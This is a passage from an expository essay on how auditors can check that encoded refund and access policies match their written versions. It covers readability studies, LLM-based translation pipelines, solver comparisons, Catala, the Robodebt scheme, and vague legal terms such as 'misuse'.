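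Readable names can also mislead. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter, who tested computer scientists trained in the specification language Z. When the formal text referred to real things, readers tended to reason from what they knew about those things instead of from the logic. A predicate called `Approved` could lead to the same mistake. The shop's rule does not check the account receiving the money, but an auditor may assume that `Approved` covers it because a sensible manager would check it.

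Readers can also misjudge how permissions and prohibitions combine. *More than skin deep* (2011) reports a study in which 54 people wrote access rules under different methods of resolving conflicts between "allow" and "deny". The method significantly affected their accuracy in five of six tasks. The study tested writing, not reading, but a reader who assumes the wrong method can also predict the wrong verdict. Cedar and Rego resolve these conflicts differently, so an auditor who learned on one firm's policies could misread another's.

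A firm's own programmers may not be able to help an auditor read the encoded rules. *Why Do Policy Languages Feel So Hard?* (2025) reports a survey of over 200 developers, more than half of whom had never used any of the popular policy languages. Permit.io, which sells access-control software, ran the survey.

### Derivations in plain sentences

An auditor may not need to read the code if a program can put each derivation into ordinary language. One system that does this is s(CASP), a logic-programming system developed by Joaquín Arias and colleagues. The programmer attaches a sentence template to each predicate, and the system fills in the values and prints the chain of reasons. For the coffee machine, the result might be:

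- The policy allows the refund of 240 euros on order 31, because
  - 240 euros is above the 200-euro limit, and
  - a manager approved the refund, because
    - Weber approved 240 euros for order 31,
    - Weber is a manager, and
    - the approval came before the refund.

When a refund is denied, s(CASP) can report that there is no evidence of an approval, which is more accurate than reporting that nobody approved it.

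The indentation follows the actual derivation, so the program can't add a step that wasn't in it. But the wording comes from whoever wrote the templates. If the template for `amount <= 200` reads "the amount is below the limit", the explanation of a refund of exactly 200 euros will be false. If the template for `Approved` reads "a manager checked this refund", the auditor will believe something the rule didn't establish. Someone who can read the rules has to compare each template with its rule.

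Clear sentences may also make an auditor less careful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues describe an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the model cited sources. A derivation in prose will rarely contradict itself, even when one of its facts is false, but it can cite a source for each fact. For example, the line about Weber could link to the approval record.

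How the auditor uses the explanation matters too. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced people's over-reliance on an AI system's advice by making them think through the question before accepting it, though participants disliked this. An auditor could likewise write down her own verdict on a refund before she reads the printed derivation.

Recording more evidence may not improve audits. In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) built agents that check websites against accessibility rules and record evidence for each finding. The agents found 86% of the problems that human experts had reported, but 44% of the agents' findings did not appear in the experts' reports. Mishra and colleagues point out that verifying a finding can take much more work than producing it. They leave open whether the recorded evidence improves auditors'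 work.

### Summaries by a language model

A language model can summarise a whole policy without templates, but the summary may be wrong. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, tested this on 580 access policies in an older AWS policy language. Each model explained a policy in English, then started a fresh session, wrote a new policy from that explanation and explained that one too.

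The two explanations were very similar. Among the reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, similarity scores ranged from 90.7% to 96.0%. The same models also predicted whether a policy would allow or deny 20 requests, half of which it allowed. They were right only 59.1% to 67.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model can therefore describe a policy consistently and still mispredict what it allows, so an auditor would learn very little by testing a summary against a second one.

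These were 2025 models, and current ones may well predict verdicts better. But a policy engine can compute a verdict, so there is no need for a language model to predict it. Vatsa and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and combine the two methods. In their prototype, a language model describes the requests that a policy allows, and a separate analysis checks the description against the policy. The auditor still has to trust that analysis, but she no longer has to accept a description just because it reads well.

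### Test cases and solver queries

The auditor can also run test cases. She might submit refunds of 199, 200 and 201 euros, with and without approval, and compare the engine's decisions with the written clause. She does not have to read code, and the engine applies its own rules without error, but she still has to choose the cases and know the right answers.

The route-drawing experiment suggests that people choose test cases badly. When a specification was invalid, participants who wrongly accepted it were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. Their examples were correct but showed the rule working. An auditor who submits ten ordinary refunds will likewise see only the rule working. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find edge cases and show them to the reader, who would then only have to recognise a bad outcome.

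With a solver, the auditor can ask about all requests at once, as in the search for an unapproved refund above 200 euros. She can also compare two versions of a policy. Vatsa and colleagues describe the method, which uses two formulas:

new policy allows AND old policy does not allow

old policy allows AND new policy does not allow

Suppose the shop raises its limit from 200 to 250 euros. Only unapproved refunds of more than 200 and at most 250 euros satisfy the first formula, and no refund satisfies the second. The new policy is therefore strictly more permissive, and the auditor has an exact description of the change. If neither formula had a solution, the two policies would be equivalent, even if they were written differently.

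To query a policy, an auditor has to know what to ask. Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2009), in *Escape From the Matrix*, report that it is hard to state properties worth checking that are distinct from the rules themselves. They interviewed 12 professors about who should see which documents in their department's hiring software. Only four mentioned that a person's role might change or overlap with another, as when a graduate student who can read applications becomes an applicant. A solver could have found that leak in seconds, but only if someone had asked about it. Comparing two versions of a policy avoids part of this problem because the auditor can simply ask what changed, but it won't reveal a fault that is in both.

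### Does the auditor need to read the code?

Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to make automated decisions accountable.

Seeing a program's code is not sufficient, they argue, because even experts often can't tell from the code how the program will behave. The code also doesn't show whether the organisation ran that program or what data went into it. If the program makes random choices, as a lottery does, nobody can reproduce a result from the code alone.

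An organisation does not have to reveal its code to prove certain things about a decision. First it publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rules, which nobody can read and which the organisation can't change later without detection. For each decision it then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rules, applied to the committed data, gave this result, and reveals nothing else. A customer could check that the shop had treated her under the same rules as everyone else, and the shop would not have to publish the 200-euro limit for others to exploit. Kroll and colleagues call this property procedural regularity.

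The argument that code is not sufficient also applies to encoded policies, and the experiments with human readers strengthen it. It is weaker for policies in one respect, because a Cedar policy is far easier to analyse than an ordinary program. People can use a solver to answer questions about a Cedar policy that nobody could settle for most software.

An auditor can rely on the proofs to check that the shop applied one fixed set of rules to all its customers, without reading the rules. But to check whether those rules match the shop's written policy, she needs someone to examine the rules themselves. She could hire a specialist, much as auditors hire valuers and actuaries, or write queries for a solver. Either way, a person who understands the rules has to decide what they should require. For example, the shop could publish a valid proof for each of the two 120-euro payments on order 52,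 but those proofs would not reveal that its limit applies to each payment separately.

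## Whether the code says what the written policy says

A specialist who compares the shop's code with its written policy might start with clause (a), which gives customers 30 days to request a refund. The clause doesn't specify when the 30 days begin, so the coder had to choose. One coder might count from dispatch, because the shop knows that date for certain. Another might count from delivery, because a customer can't try a product before it arrives. In Datalog, the two versions look like this:

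```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a, order, amount), Dispatched(order, s),
           Requested(order, r), r - s > 30.

Deny(a) :- Refund(a, order, amount), Delivered(order, d),
           Requested(order, r), r - d > 30.
```

Order 64 is a 45-euro desk lamp. The shop dispatched it on 2 May, the carrier delivered it on 6 May, and the customer asked for a refund on 3 June. The two versions reach opposite verdicts:

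```
From dispatch:  3 June - 2 May = 32.   32 > 30.       Therefore Deny.
From delivery:  3 June - 6 May = 28.   28 is not > 30. No denial.
                45 <= 200.                            Therefore Allow.
```

Both derivations are valid, so an auditor who saw only one would find nothing wrong with it. Neither coder misread the clause. Premise 4 requires the encoded policy to allow and forbid the same actions as the written one, but the written clause doesn't settle whether the shop owes this customer a refund. Each coder decided that by typing `Dispatched` or `Delivered`, and may not have told anyone.

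The coder has to interpret even a 30-day period, which looks far easier to encode than a word with no settled meaning, such as "misuse". She must decide whether the day of delivery counts as the first day, and whether an email that arrives at 23:50 on the last day is in time if the agent reads it the next morning.

If the shop had two coders encode the clause independently, a solver could compare their versions as it compares an old policy with a new one. It would report that the versions give different results for every request made more than 30 days after dispatch but no more than 30 days after delivery. The shop's managers could then choose between them. This doubles the work, though, and it would not reveal a choice that both coders happened to make the same way.

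### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit looks like an ideal law to automate. Speeding is a strict liability offence, which, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains, requires no proof of what the offender knew or intended. A program therefore only has to compare the vehicle's speed with the limit.

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would find speeding violations and issue mock tickets. Each received the same speed data from a commuter's car and the same table of speed limits. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), they were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks.

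One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group received a spoken briefing and a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. For the same drive, the implementations issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The specification reduced the differences within the third group but did not eliminate them.

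Programs that enforce the same speed limit can issue very different numbers of tickets. Suppose the limit is 55 miles per hour and the car records five speeds: 57, 58, 56, 54 and 57. A program that treats each reading above the limit as an offence issues four tickets. If it treats consecutive readings above the limit as a single offence, it issues two. If it allows a tolerance of 5 miles per hour, as many police officers do, it issues none. A traffic law written for officers with speed guns is little help in choosing between these programs, because an officer seldom has a continuous record of a car's speed.

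Some students realised that their programs were too strict. Ars Technica reports that those in the letter-of-the-law group in particular found that their programs had issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the programmers said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own software, except for one who would agree if she could build in an exemption for herself.

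These coders were students with no legal training and nobody to ask what the law intended. A coder at the shop could ask a manager whether the 30 days run from dispatch or delivery, but only if she noticed the question. According to Robohub, Shay and colleagues concluded that someone with the authority to make rules must decide such details, and they cautioned against outsourcing the coding to third parties. Kyndryl's customers outsource it when they let Kyndryl translate their rules. This could still work if Kyndryl sent each such choice back to the customer and recorded the answer for auditors to read.

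Lawmakers don't necessarily avoid ambiguity by writing with machines in mind. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) finds some ambiguity in a road transport regulation that automatic procedures can enforce.

### Adding a lawyer

Scholars had recommended encoding only clear rules and putting a lawyer on the team, but *Code-ifying the Law* (2024) points out that they had little evidence about how translating law into code works in practice. Escher, Bilik and colleagues therefore watched fifteen teams translate an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code, which they chose because it contained both clear and open-ended provisions. Each team had to build a tool that lets members of the public enter their circumstances and learn how the law applies to them.

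Five of the teams had one computer scientist, four had two, and six had a computer scientist and a legal expert. The computer scientists were advanced students with experience of web programming, and the legal experts were senior law students. Escher and colleagues collected over 100 hours of screen recordings, along with conversations, messages and successive versions of the code.

Even the teams with a legal expert mostly produced tools that gave incorrect legal advice and represented the law as stricter than it is. The participants did not recognise these errors, and the computer scientists in particular were more confident in their tools than the results justified.

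Escher and colleagues trace the errors to a difference in training. Computer scientists learn to reason only within a fixed set of rules, whereas lawyers learn to interpret a rule in light of its purpose, its context and how courts apply it. For example, a strict reader would enforce every non-compete clause, while a court might release some employees from theirs. The teams had no method for reconciling the two approaches, so the code often left out what the lawyer knew.

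The study is qualitative, and its fifteen teams are too few to measure how much a lawyer helps. An experienced bankruptcy lawyer with months to test the software would presumably do better than a student in a study session. Escher and colleagues reply that many real projects also have short deadlines and staff without training in the other field. They cite a Colorado benefits system that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", though the term appeared in no statute or administrative guidance.

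For an auditor, the most important result is that the teams didn't notice their mistakes. So even if the shop's coder and lawyer sincerely say that they have checked the policy, their statement is weak evidence for premise 4. The shop has a reason to investigate errors that make its code too generous, because it loses money on them. When the code is too strict, customers like the one with the lamp lose money instead, and many will assume that the shop has applied its policy correctly.

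### When coders agree

If independent coders produce the same code, one might take this as evidence that it is right. Alice Witt, Anna Huggins, Guido Governatori and Joshua Buckley studied how far coders agree in two related papers, *Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code* (2021) and *Encoding Legislation* (2023). Participants with legal training encoded selected provisions of Australia's Copyright Act 1968.

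Witt and colleagues made the coders' versions significantly more similar by checking, by hand and with software, that everyone followed the same programming language and conventions. Such checks remove differences in style, such as when one coder writes a condition as a single predicate and another splits it into three.

The participants also ran into problems that no coding convention could resolve. Some sentences were grammatically ambiguous, and some provisions depended on other parts of the Act or on other legal texts. Suppose the shop's policy covered "unopened games and headphones". Two coders with the same style guide might both apply "unopened" only to the games and write matching code, but a court might apply it to the headphones as well.

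Witt and colleagues therefore separate coding validation, which checks the form of the code, from what they call legal alignment, which brings the code closer to the meaning courts would give the statute. Courts rarely rule on a private refund policy, so the shop's nearest equivalent to a court decision is a ruling by the managers who wrote the policy, provided they put the ruling in writing before a dispute arises.

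### From prose to rules with a language model

Language models can now draft encoded policies in seconds, and researchers have built pipelines that check the drafts automatically. These pipelines measure success in quite different ways, so an auditor who reads that a translation is 95% accurate needs to know what that percentage measures.

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline called Policy→Tests, which splits a document into paragraphs and picks out passages that seem to contain duties or prohibitions. A language model then fills in a form for each rule, with fields for whom it covers, its conditions, its exceptions, what it requires and what evidence would show compliance. Further steps look for faults, repair them and merge duplicates. Finally, a language model labels each rule as testable or not, depending on whether an objective test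 could show if someone had complied.

They ran it on four documents: eight articles of the EU AI Act, part of a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, the privacy rule under HIPAA (the US law on health information), and Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI. For comparison, human annotators extracted rules from a sample of passages.

| Document | Rules after merging | Judged testable | Coverage | Similarity of fields |
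|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| NIST framework | 117 | 43.6% | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| HIPAA privacy rule | 77 | 85.7% | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft standard | 140 | 75.0% | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Coverage is the share of the annotators' findings that the pipeline also found. For the AI Act, the pipeline found rules in an average of 11 of the 20 passages where the annotators had found them. With so few passages, the coverage estimate is uncertain by about 0.20 in either direction. A rule that the pipeline misses doesn't appear in its output, so an auditor who reads only the encoded policy can't tell that it is missing. She has to start from the written document and look for each rule in the code.

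Coverage also doesn't show whether the pipeline correctly encoded the passages it found. The last column measures how closely the contents of the fields match the annotators' version, where 1 means full agreement. Datla and colleagues describe their rules as closely matching strong human baselines, which is hard to reconcile with scores of 0.24 to 0.30. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because two people can word the same condition differently. In a separate comparison of models and settings, the best coverage was 0.94, but field similarity was still only 0.39.

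The share of testable rules partly reflects what each document covers. HIPAA's privacy rule contains many specific duties about disclosing records, while much of the AI Act concerns how a provider should design and manage a system. But a model judged which rules were testable, and "testable" covers more than a policy engine could check. The evidence the model could name included logs, configuration files and attestations. It named a system's inputs and outputs as evidence for 31 of the HIPAA rules and none of the AI Act rules.

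The output is also less executable than the title suggests, because the conditions, exceptions and requirements are still ordinary sentences stored in labelled fields. Somebody has to translate them into Rego or another formal language before an engine can evaluate them.

Even removing duplicate rules can change what a policy requires. From Article 10 of the AI Act, the pipeline extracted a duty to verify and document that other data would not suffice for detecting bias, and a duty to state in the records of processing activities why the provider needed sensitive personal data and why alternatives would not work. A firm that verified the point but documented it only in an engineering report would meet the first duty and break the second. Datla and colleagues nevertheless present merging the two rules as a success, on the grounds that both express one obligation.

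### Code that compiles

In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) present a tool that turns a sentence about who may do what into Rego code. The tool extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose, writes a policy from them and tests the result. They ran it on 485 access rules from an existing research dataset.

The tool rejected 96 of the sentences because they were too ambiguous or lacked a clear permission or prohibition. Of the 389 it accepted, 371 became Rego code that compiled, giving the headline figure of 95.3%. Compiling shows only that the code follows Rego's grammar, so clause (b) would still compile if its limit were written as 2,000 euros instead of 200.

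Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy therefore also generated two tests for each policy. A positive test submits a request that the policy should allow, and a negative test submits one that it should deny. When a language model wrote the tests, 82.2% of the policies passed the positive test and 98.9% passed the negative one. When fixed rules generated the tests, 62.1% passed the positive test and 97.1% passed the negative one.

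The negative result is weaker evidence than it seems, because every generated policy denies by default, and a policy that never allowed anything would pass all its negative tests. The positive tests are more demanding, and 66 of the 371 policies failed theirs. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute these failures mainly to badly generated tests for complicated policies, not to defects in the code. They may be right, but they don't report having people compare the code with the original sentences. Of all 485 sentences, 63% became code that passed its positive test.

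A more basic problem is that the tool derives the code and the tests from the same extracted parts. Suppose a rule reads, "Managers may approve large refunds during business hours", and the model fails to extract "during business hours". The code will let a manager approve a refund at midnight. The positive test will submit a manager's approval and expect "allow", while the negative test might submit a clerk's approval and expect "deny". The code will pass both. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognise the risk of such correlated errors and plan to separate test writing from policy writing by using a different model or involving people.

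### Translating back

Palumbo and colleagues, whose FORGE system runs Datalog policies, built a translation pipeline with more independent checks. They say that a language model's translation carries no formal guarantee.

The pipeline first breaks the written policy into numbered requirements, each with a single condition. Every Datalog rule must cite the requirement it implements, and every requirement must have at least one rule. These checks catch requirements that the model omitted and rules that it added without a basis in the policy, but they don't catch a rule that cites the right requirement and misstates it.

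Next, a model translates each rule back into English without seeing the original requirement, and the pipeline compares the two sentences. If the model had seen "within 30 days of delivery", it might read those words into a rule that counts from dispatch. Back-translation works less well where the original is vague. If clause (a) came back as "deny refunds requested more than 30 days after dispatch", a careful reader would notice the added word, but a hasty one might think the sentences meant the same.

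The pipeline also checks the translated rules against recordings of the agent at work. If a rule looks for a message from a "manager" and the shop's software labels such messages "staff", the rule will never match, and the engine will not report an error. Finally, a language model judge reads the written policy and the conversation before each recorded tool call and decides whether the call was permissible. The pipeline revises the Datalog policy until it agrees with the judge on every call or a review finds that the judge was mistaken.

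Palumbo and colleagues ran this pipeline five times on the airline policy from τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark. They built each translation from recordings of ten tasks and tested it on three others, with five trials per task. Every translation had reached full agreement with the judge, but success rates on the new tasks ranged from 67% to 100%, with an average of 89%. Five earlier translations, made with a different configuration, averaged 85%, with a low of 53%. With a policy written by hand, all 15 trials succeeded.

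Seven of the eight failures in the main test came from a single task, in which the engine blocked a legitimate cancellation. The written policy gives customers several ways to qualify:

```
business cabin
OR booked within the last 24 hours
OR the airline cancelled the flight
OR (has travel insurance AND gives a covered reason)
```

Under the written policy, customers need a covered reason, such as illness, only if they rely on insurance to cancel. The main error in the translated policies was that they required a covered reason for every cancellation, so a business-class passenger who had changed her plans could no longer cancel.

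The judge missed this because the recordings contained only three attempted cancellations and it had labeled all three as violations. A rule that denied every cancellation would have matched its labels in all three cases. When the shop checks a translation, it should also test requests that the policy should allow, especially ones that qualify in an unusual way.

The judge and the translator were also the same underlying model, so the judge would not flag a misreading that both shared. The final test may also understate how often the encoded policy is too lenient, because it measured whether the agent completed the customer's task. If the agent refused an improper cancellation on its own, the score would not show that the encoded policy would have allowed it.

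AWS makes a much stronger claim for a related product, Automated Reasoning checks, which turns a document into logical rules and uses a solver to check a model's answers against them. AWS advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy. This best-case figure describes how well the product judges answers, not whether the rules match the document. AWS leaves that second check largely to customers, asking them to review and test the rules.

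### Writing the law and the program in one file

Another approach is to compare the text and the code while writing the code. *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (2021), by Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko, presents a language designed for this purpose. A Catala file contains the full text of a statute, with the code for each provision directly below that provision. A lawyer and a programmer work through the file together, a few lines at a time.

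For clause (a), the lawyer and the programmer would copy the sentence about 30 days into the file, and the programmer would start writing a line of code to compute the deadline. She would need a starting date, and the lawyer would see that the sentence doesn't give one. They could ask the managers before writing any more code and record the answer in the file. An auditor could later check the policy and the code side by side. If the programmer had skipped a clause, the auditor would see a paragraph of policy with no code under it.

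Catala also follows the usual structure of statutes, in which a general rule comes first and exceptions may appear many pages later. The programmer can write each exception beneath the provision that creates it, and the compiler combines them. In an ordinary program, she would have to gather the exceptions into one long condition that no longer resembles the statute. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes a similar aim for M++, a language for the French tax code meant to reproduce the law's working "section by section, clause by clause".

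Merigoux and colleagues tried Catala on several legal texts, including a section of US income tax law and the rules for French family benefits. While encoding the family benefits rules, they found an error in the official implementation. *Rules, Computation and Politics* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2023) later examined previously unnoticed programming choices in the software that calculates French housing benefits. Finding such choices in software already in use is good evidence that the method makes people read closely.

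Catala's designers also proved mathematically that the central steps of its compiler, which turns Catala code into a running program, are correct. The proof does not cover the translation of the statute into Catala code, which still depends on the lawyer and programmer who write the code together.

The bankruptcy experiment doesn't settle whether such pairs can work, because its teams had to invent their own way of working together and their lawyers often had no practical way to check what the programmers wrote. Catala gives the pair a common text and a fixed order for discussing it. It is uncertain whether that is enough to prevent the errors that Escher and colleagues observed, because there appears to be no experiment that compares Catala pairs with ordinary ones. Catala's designers also chose laws that already describe calculations, and their own involvement may have contributed to the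 results. An organisation has to pay a lawyer and a programmer to go through every provision together, and again whenever the text changes. That is easier to justify for a national benefits system than for a shop's refund policy, though a four-clause policy would take only an afternoon.

### Robodebt

Code can also carry out unlawful instructions exactly. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a largely automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme and reported in 2023.

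Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had income figures only for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the system could calculate a debt unless they showed that the average was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

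Suppose a woman had no work for the first 13 fortnights of a year and correctly reported an income of zero while she received benefits. She then found a job, left the benefit system and earned 1,000 dollars in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. Suppose also, to keep the numbers simple, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 300 in a fortnight. The scheme would calculate:

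```
13,000 / 26 = 500          average income per fortnight
(500 - 300) x 0.5 = 100    supposed overpayment per fortnight
100 x 13 = 1,300           debt
```

The arithmetic is all correct, but she owes nothing. The law tied her entitlement to her actual income in each fortnight, and an annual average is evidence of that only if she earned about the same all year. People on benefits often have irregular work, so the assumption of steady earnings was least reliable for the people the government applied it to.

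The commission found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the legislation, but the government went ahead. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated from such an average was invalid, and in 2020 it announced it would refund about 470,000 debts, worth 721 million Australian dollars. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Escher and colleagues cite assessments that attribute its haphazard design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and reduce spending.

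None of the methods for checking a translation would have found the mismatch if people had applied them only to the code and the government's instructions, because it was the instruction to average that did not match the statute. A lawyer and a programmer could have encoded that instruction line by line, a model could have translated the code back into the same instruction, and a solver could have confirmed that the two were equivalent. An auditor who tests premise 4 therefore has to decide which text the code should match, and then whether that text is consistent with the law above it.

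The same can happen on a small scale at the shop. Suppose its managers settle the question about clause (a) by writing that the 30 days run from dispatch. The shop dispatches a parcel on 1 June, and the carrier delivers it on 21 June. On 3 July, 32 days after dispatch, the customer asks to return it. The engine denies the refund, as the written policy requires. But the EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives customers 14 days from delivery to withdraw from most online purchases, and only 12 have passed.

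## Ambiguous terms, exceptions and conflicts

Suppose the shop's managers correct clause (a) so that the 30 days run from delivery, and the coder encodes it exactly. The engine can then count the days for every order, because the carrier records each delivery. Clause (c) is harder to apply because it rules out refunds for goods that show "signs of misuse", and no carrier, bank or database can report whether a scratch is such a sign. Premise 5 assumes that the facts the engine receives settle every term in the rule, but whether facts can settle an unclear term depends on why it is unclear.

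### Six ways a rule can be unclear

People often call any unclear rule ambiguous, but the word covers several problems that need different remedies:

- Ambiguity: a sentence has two or more distinct meanings. In clause (b), "a refund above 200 euros" can mean a single payment or everything the shop pays back on an order.
- Vagueness: a term has no sharp boundary. A cracked headband is a sign of misuse and a fingerprint isn't, but nobody can say at what depth a scratch becomes one.
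- Open texture: a case arises that nobody foresaw, and the ordinary meaning of the term gives no answer. A customer returns spotless headphones on which she has installed her own software. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann coined the term in the 1940s.
- Deliberate discretion: the rule's authors leave a choice to whoever applies it. Clause (d) lets the shop make a "reasonable exception" for hardship.
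- Gap: the policy has no rule for the case. The recipient of a gift wants a refund, and no clause settles whether the money goes to her or to the buyer.
- Conflict: two rules require incompatible things. A product page promises "your money back within 14 days, whatever the reason", and a customer returns a cracked pair on day 10.

The managers can settle a known ambiguity, gap or conflict with a ruling, which the coder then encodes. Such problems may be rarer than one would expect. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) encoded most of a citizenship statute for *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They found less imprecision than they had expected, and they could usually identify the intended meaning of imprecise or ambiguous text with little difficulty.

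A ruling can narrow a vague term but seldom removes every borderline case. It can't cover a case that nobody has thought of, and if it settles a discretionary question in advance, it removes the discretion. Vagueness, unforeseen cases and discretion therefore threaten Premise 5 the most.

### No vehicles in the park

The standard example in legal philosophy is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, says the rule plainly forbids a car, but asks whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argues that people can communicate only if general words have standard instances that nobody doubts, which he calls the core of settled meaning. A penumbra of debatable cases surrounds this core, and these cases share some features with the standard instances but lack others.

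Hart argues that deduction can't settle a case in the penumbra of a word's meaning, because somebody first has to decide whether the word covers it. "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded," he writes, and someone must take responsibility for the label. The decision can still be rational, but on grounds other than a logical relation to premises. A policy engine given `Vehicle(skates)` will correctly derive that the skates are forbidden, but whoever entered that fact had already decided the case.

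If Hart is right, the damage to premise 5 is limited. The engine can handle cars, and people can handle roller skates.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argues that even a word's core meaning does not settle whether a rule applies. In his view, interpretation seldom depends on single words, and easy cases are easy only because everyone can see what the rule is for. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, a noisy car must stay out whether the rule protects quiet or safety, so nobody needs to ask which. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a standard example of a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule forbids it.

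His other example is a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. Police arrest two men. One is a passenger waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., who sits upright and snores gently. The other has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. An encoded version might read:

```
Fine(p) :- InStation(p), Asleep(p).
```

The engine would fine the passenger, who was asleep, and release the man with the blanket, who was not. Both facts are accurate, and a medical sensor could supply them. Fuller suggests that a judge could instead release the passenger and fine the man with the blanket without being unfaithful to the law, by reading "sleep" as something like spreading oneself out to spend the night.

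For Hart, the risk lies in labelling doubtful objects, so an auditor should look for doubtful labels. For Fuller, a verdict can be wrong even when the label is beyond doubt, so the auditor also has to check cases in which every fact was clear.

### How people weigh a rule's letter against its purpose

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested how people apply rules. In one study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant that had banned dogs after one had run around and barked at customers. The volunteers largely agreed that a guide dog was a dog, with an average rating of 6.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, but only 48% said that bringing it in broke the rule. For a quiet dog that a customer carried in her bag, 90% saw a violation.

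In another study, 200 volunteers judged cases under four rules, including "no shoes in the house", whose purpose is to keep the floor clean. Some cases broke the letter of the rule without harming its purpose, such as wearing brand-new shoes indoors. Others followed the letter but went against the purpose, such as walking in with muddy bare feet. The estimated probability that a participant would see a violation was 93% when an action violated both letter and purpose, 62% when it violated only the letter, 22% when it violated only the purpose, and 4% when it violated neither. People with legal training showed the same pattern.

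So the rule's wording counted for more than its purpose, but both mattered. A policy engine applies only the wording. It denies the refund to the customer who spent a month in hospital and allows the split refund on order 52, just as a strict reader would say that the new shoes break the rule and the muddy feet don't.

People's judgments also depended on which questions they were asked. In a study with 364 participants, everyone rated whether a person had broken a rule, but only some also rated whether the person was morally blameworthy. Those not asked about blame rated breaches of the rule's letter and breaches of its purpose about equally, at 3.46 and 3.54 on a seven-point scale. Those asked about blame rated them 4.58 and 3.45. They apparently read the rule more literally because they could record blame separately. The participants were volunteers judging invented cases, but the result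 suggests that the form on which a warehouse worker records "misuse" can affect what she records.

There is a case for applying a rule as written even when the result is poor. Struchiner and colleagues summarise the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's view that this is faster and cheaper, and that judges who do it may make fewer mistakes overall than judges who look for the best outcome each time. Rules applied this way are also more predictable, and an auditor can check a verdict more easily against a rule's text than against its aim.

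### Fixing a threshold

Order 70 is a pair of 90-euro headphones. The customer returns them on day 12 with an 8-millimetre scratch on the left earpiece. The coder can make clause (c) computable by choosing a number:

```
Misused(order) :- ScratchLength(order, mm), mm > 5.
Deny(a) :- Refund(a, order, amount), Misused(order).
```

The scratch is longer than the 5-millimetre limit, so the engine denies the refund. AWS advises customers to replace "reasonable" with a figure in this way. The auditor sees the measurement, the limit and the result, and can check them all with a photograph and a scale.

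She doesn't see why the limit is 5 millimetres. The rule also denies a refund when the courier made the scratch, and allows one for headphones that fell into a bath and dried without a mark. The problem is worse for clause (d). If the coder defined hardship as at least 14 days in hospital, someone who spent 13 days there, or whose husband had died, would get nothing.

The threshold satisfies premise 5 but not premise 4, because the engine now applies a clearer rule than the one the managers wrote. The managers can fix this by adopting the threshold as the written policy and publishing it. Customers would then know which threshold applies, but the shop could no longer use its judgement under clause (d).

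### Leaving the term for someone to fill in

The coder can also leave the predicate `Misused(order)` undefined and let a person or a language model decide whether it is true. Sergot and colleagues did this with the British Nationality Act 1981. In the summer of 1983, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into logical rules in two months, without expert legal help. The program worked backwards from a question such as "Is Peter a British citizen?" to the conditions for citizenship, then to the conditions for those, until it reached terms that the Act doesn't define.

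Most of these were concrete, such as a date of birth. Some were vague, such as "being of good character" or "having sufficient knowledge of English". Such phrases appeared only at the lowest level of detail, so they didn't disturb the logic above them. The simplest treatment was to assume that the vague term applied and attach it to the answer as a condition:

*Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character.*

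The program could also ask the user about matters left undefined and later explain how it had used the answers. The Act let the Secretary of State extend a period from twelve months to six years in special circumstances. Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule for the standard period and another for the extension, which applied only if the Secretary of State decided that it should. An auditor could use such a rule to check that the right official had made the decision, but not to judge whether it was a good one.

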